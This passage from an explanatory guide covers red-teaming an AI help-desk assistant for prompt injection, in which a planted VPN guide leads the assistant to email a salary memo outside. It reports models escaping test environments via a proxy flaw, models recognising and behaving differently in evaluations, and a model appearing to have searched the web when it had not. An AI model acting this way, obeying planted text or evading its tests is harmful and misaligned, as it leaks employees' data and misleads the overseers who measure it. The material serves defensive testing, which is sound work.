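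The safeguards are harder to transfer. A human tester who gets into a payroll database can stop there and take a screenshot, but in a prompt injection the assistant carries out the last steps, and the tester cannot rely on it to stop. The planted document may also affect any employee who asks the VPN question. A penetration tester can often prove that a route exists by using it once, but measuring a success rate takes hundreds of runs, each of which could leak data. For an AI agent, live testing is therefore best suited to confirming that a route exists, and a controlled environment to measuring how often an attack works.

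### How much realism the internet adds

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a cyber evaluation, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. Building these evaluations is the company's business, and it made the argument while explaining how models had got out of one of its own environments. The argument is still reasonable when the aim is to learn what a model could do for an attacker, because a model that cannot look up a vulnerability or download a tool may fail at an attack it could carry out in the real world.

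Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk, without saying where the balance should lie. AISI originally gave its agents open access for much the same reason as Irregular. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It has since restricted access, and hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism. AISI could measure the loss by running the same exercise with open and restricted access, but the open-access runs would carry the risk it wants to avoid.

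The argument has little force for the help-desk test. The assistant does not browse the web, so the internet matters only as the place where a stolen memo would go, and a mock outbox can stand in for that. If the company later adds a web-search tool, the team will have several options between an empty network and the open internet:

| Option | What stays realistic | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
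| Replica of an outside service | The agent can use it freely and see the effects | Features and faults that the team did not copy |
| Recorded responses | Each reply is one that the real service once gave | Anything the agent does that nobody recorded |
| Responses written by another model | The agent can make requests that nobody foresaw | Cases where a plausible reply is wrong |
| Approved destinations | The service is real and up to date | Everything outside the list |

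Recorded tool outputs are good for comparing two models. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes replaying past investigations with a new model, which receives the old tool outputs and makes no live calls. The same plan would give different results on live systems, because they have changed since the recording. Recordings work less well in a security test, because a successful attack makes the agent do something new, for which there is no recorded output.

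A second model can fill in the missing replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 120,000 records of coding agents working inside OpenAI, where the researchers also work. They gave the second model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to some network services. A judging model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this material and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

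The judge was GPT-5.4, the same model that wrote the simulated replies, so a stronger judge might still notice differences. A convincing reply can also be wrong about a fact the security test depends on, such as whether the real mail server would have rejected the message.

Letting an agent connect to approved destinations gives it access to a real service, but also a route out of the test environment. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, OpenAI's models began their July 2026 breach by exploiting an unknown flaw in a package-cache proxy, which fetches software for the test machines. A local mirror avoids this risk because it has no outside connection.

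Diario TI recommends starting with replicas and invented targets, then moving to approved destinations with decoy data. It would reserve outside access for exceptional cases, with human approval for any action that changes something. It also says the people who design a test should not be the only ones who decide whether a connection stays open. This is sensible, since a designer who wants to see a model's full ability has a reason to keep the connection open.

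### Models that recognise a test

The EU's live tests are secret because security staff who knew about one would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well because the test appears to be scored, or carelessly because its actions appear to have no real consequences.

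*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of evaluations and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. A score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. The higher score for agents is a concern for the help-desk team because its assistant is an agent.

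Li and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, repeated the measurement with 12 models. They used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They also wrote or adapted 20 questions about the transcripts, such as whether the interaction served a genuine need or measured the model's performance. For each model, they chose the questions that worked best on a sample of the transcripts, up to a maximum of five. A transcript's rating is the share of those questions to which the model answers "evaluation".

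The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. These scores do not show how much models have improved since Needham's study, because the transcripts and questions were different. The choice of questions alone could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The ratings also depended on which model had written the transcript, and every judge rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

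Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs in every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Both studies asked the model directly, so they measured whether it can recognise a test when prompted, but it may not do so unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how people would oversee or judge it. They found such signs in 0.84% to 76% of runs, depending on the group of evaluations, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

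There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed after researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition.

None of these measurements involved prompt injection, where it matters whether the model is responding to signs of an attack or signs of a test. If the help-desk assistant ignores the hidden paragraph because it looks like an attack, it should do the same in production. That doesn't follow if it ignores the paragraph because the employee is called Test User 3 and the mailbox is empty, since production lacks those clues. The team can measure their effect by running the attack with and without them. If the attack works in 9% of runs with the clues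 and 18% without, the test with clues understated the success rate by half.

In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. A model that treats its environment as simulated may behave worse in a test than in real use, so the test can also overstate the danger.

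### Tests built from real conversations

One way to remove the clues is to start from conversations that really happened. OpenAI has developed such production evaluations, which Williams and colleagues used to predict how new models would behave after release:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
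3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. An automated grader counted how often the replies showed each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The new replies showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in production, far closer than the rates in any traditional evaluation. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method had predicted the direction 84% of the time.

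It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was underestimating by a factor of 21 how often the model would, in production, use the browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched the web.

Tests built from real conversations can still seem artificial. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of existing conversations, and the original model's style still affected how test-like the results seemed. The method also finds few attacks, because most users are not attackers. Williams and colleagues note that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. A security team would have to add the attack and use the real conversation only as its setting.

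That setting is made of production data, which the team has worked hard to keep out. In its main experiments, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and business accounts and published only totals. A company with 300 employees would find this much harder, because staff may not feel free to refuse and their questions can identify them even with names removed.

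Public data avoids this problem, but predictions based on it are less accurate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents it as a way for people outside AI companies to run this kind of test. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to have them published. On average, the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. WildChat consists of ordinary chats, and nobody has yet shown that such a collection works for agents with tools.

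A simpler option is for the help-desk team to ask volunteers to use the test assistant for a day, with invented names and problems. Their conversations will have the typing errors, changes of subject and impatient follow-ups that scripted questions lack. The team can then save the conversations and insert the attack at a chosen point.

### Attack sets that go stale

A frozen set of attacks becomes less informative as defences improve. The people who maintain a filter see which attacks get through and change the filter to block them, so the success rate falls even if a new attack would work as well as ever. Real attackers can study a defence before choosing what to send, and those who adapt this way succeed more often than tests with a fixed set suggest. For example, CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%, and the filters in Kumar and Sahaym's 2026 study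 missed far more planted texts once the wording changed.

Williams and colleagues found a similar weakness in a fixed set of prompts that had made earlier OpenAI models misbehave. They used the set to predict whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model. For types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these predictions were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions from replaying recent conversations were right 92% of the time for the same types. The old prompts were also unusually difficult, so their age explains only part of the gap. The study did not involve attackers who adapt.

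The help-desk team still needs its frozen attacks, because it can't compare this month's filter with last month's if the attacks have changed as well. It can keep two sets side by side:

| | Regression set | Exploratory set |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The same every time | New ones, written against the current defences |
| Purpose | To find out whether a fix still works | To find out whether a determined attacker can still get the memo out |
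| What the team holds constant | Wordings, grader and number of runs | The testers' time, number of attempts and knowledge of the defences |
| Result | A success rate with its margin of error | The attacks that worked, and the effort each one took |

The team should report the two results separately. Suppose that after a year of fixes the 20 original wordings work in only 1% of runs, but in just one day two testers find five new wordings that work in 20%. The old fixes still hold, but the assistant is still vulnerable to new wordings.

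Once an exploratory attack works, the team can add it to the next version of the regression set. If it adds all five, the set's average rises from 1% to (20 × 1% + 5 × 20%) ÷ 25 = 4.8%, although the assistant is the same. The team should therefore keep publishing the result for the original 20 and run the new set on the previous configuration for comparison. It can also withhold a few successful attacks from the people who write the filter, to see whether their next fix works on wordings they have not seen.

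### Checking fidelity

The team can check how far its results apply to production by listing every known difference between the two systems and predicting how each one affects the success rate:

| Difference from production | Predicted effect on the test | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The invented documents are tidier | Too many successes, because the planted guide ranks higher | Compare the guide's score with the live search results |
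| The assistant's account lacks an old group membership | Too little stolen | Compare the two lists of permissions |
| The mock mail server accepts every address | Too many successes | Compare its rules with the real server's |
| The mailbox is empty and the names look false | Too few successes, if the model becomes cautious | Run the attack with and without these clues |
| No technician sees the outgoing mail | Too many successes, if a technician would stop it | Try a harmless version in production |

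The team should write down its predictions before checking them, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and traced their errors to two sources, the test environment and the use of older conversations. To measure the first, they ran the same model on its own recent conversations in the test environment and compared the misbehaviour rates with production. To measure the second, they changed only the conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without the environment's effect, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

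They also found that the two kinds of error can partly cancel out. The help-desk test could likewise give the right success rate only because a lenient mail server offset an overcautious model. Changing either one would then make the result wrong, so the team should check each difference separately.

Some differences can only be checked in production. The team should save this for serious findings that depend on production's own connections, and use a harmless payload, an instruction that proves the attack works without exposing or damaging anything. For the help desk, the hidden paragraph could ask the assistant to email the sentence "VPN guide received", with a canary, to a mailbox on a domain the team owns. Several of the EU's safeguards for live tests also make sense here:

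1. The team gets written approval, including from whoever runs the mail system, and tells as few other people as possible.
2. It makes the planted guide readable only by one test account, so that no other employee's question can retrieve it.
3. It sets a time at which the guide and the account stop working automatically.
4. One person watches each run and can cut off the assistant's access to email.
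5. Afterwards, the team removes the guide from the document store, index and caches, deletes any memory notes, and searches for the canary to make sure nothing remains.

If the agent can run code or change records, even a harmless instruction could lead to something worse. In that case, the team can check the stages separately, without letting the agent connect them. For example, it can confirm that the live search finds the guide and that the mail server accepts the outside address.

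A model may send a harmless sentence more readily than a salary memo, so the team should also try the harmless sentence in the test environment. Suppose the model sends the sentence in 40% of runs there and the memo in 18%. It then sends the harmless sentence in 9 of 20 production runs. That 45% rate is close enough to 40% to suggest that the two environments behave alike, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The 18% is then a reasonable estimate for the memo in production, with similar uncertainty.

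If the harmless version never works in those 20 runs, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since 0.6^20 is about 0.00004. Something in production is stopping the attack, and the team needs to find out what it is. Otherwise, somebody could remove it without knowing that it protects the company's salaries.
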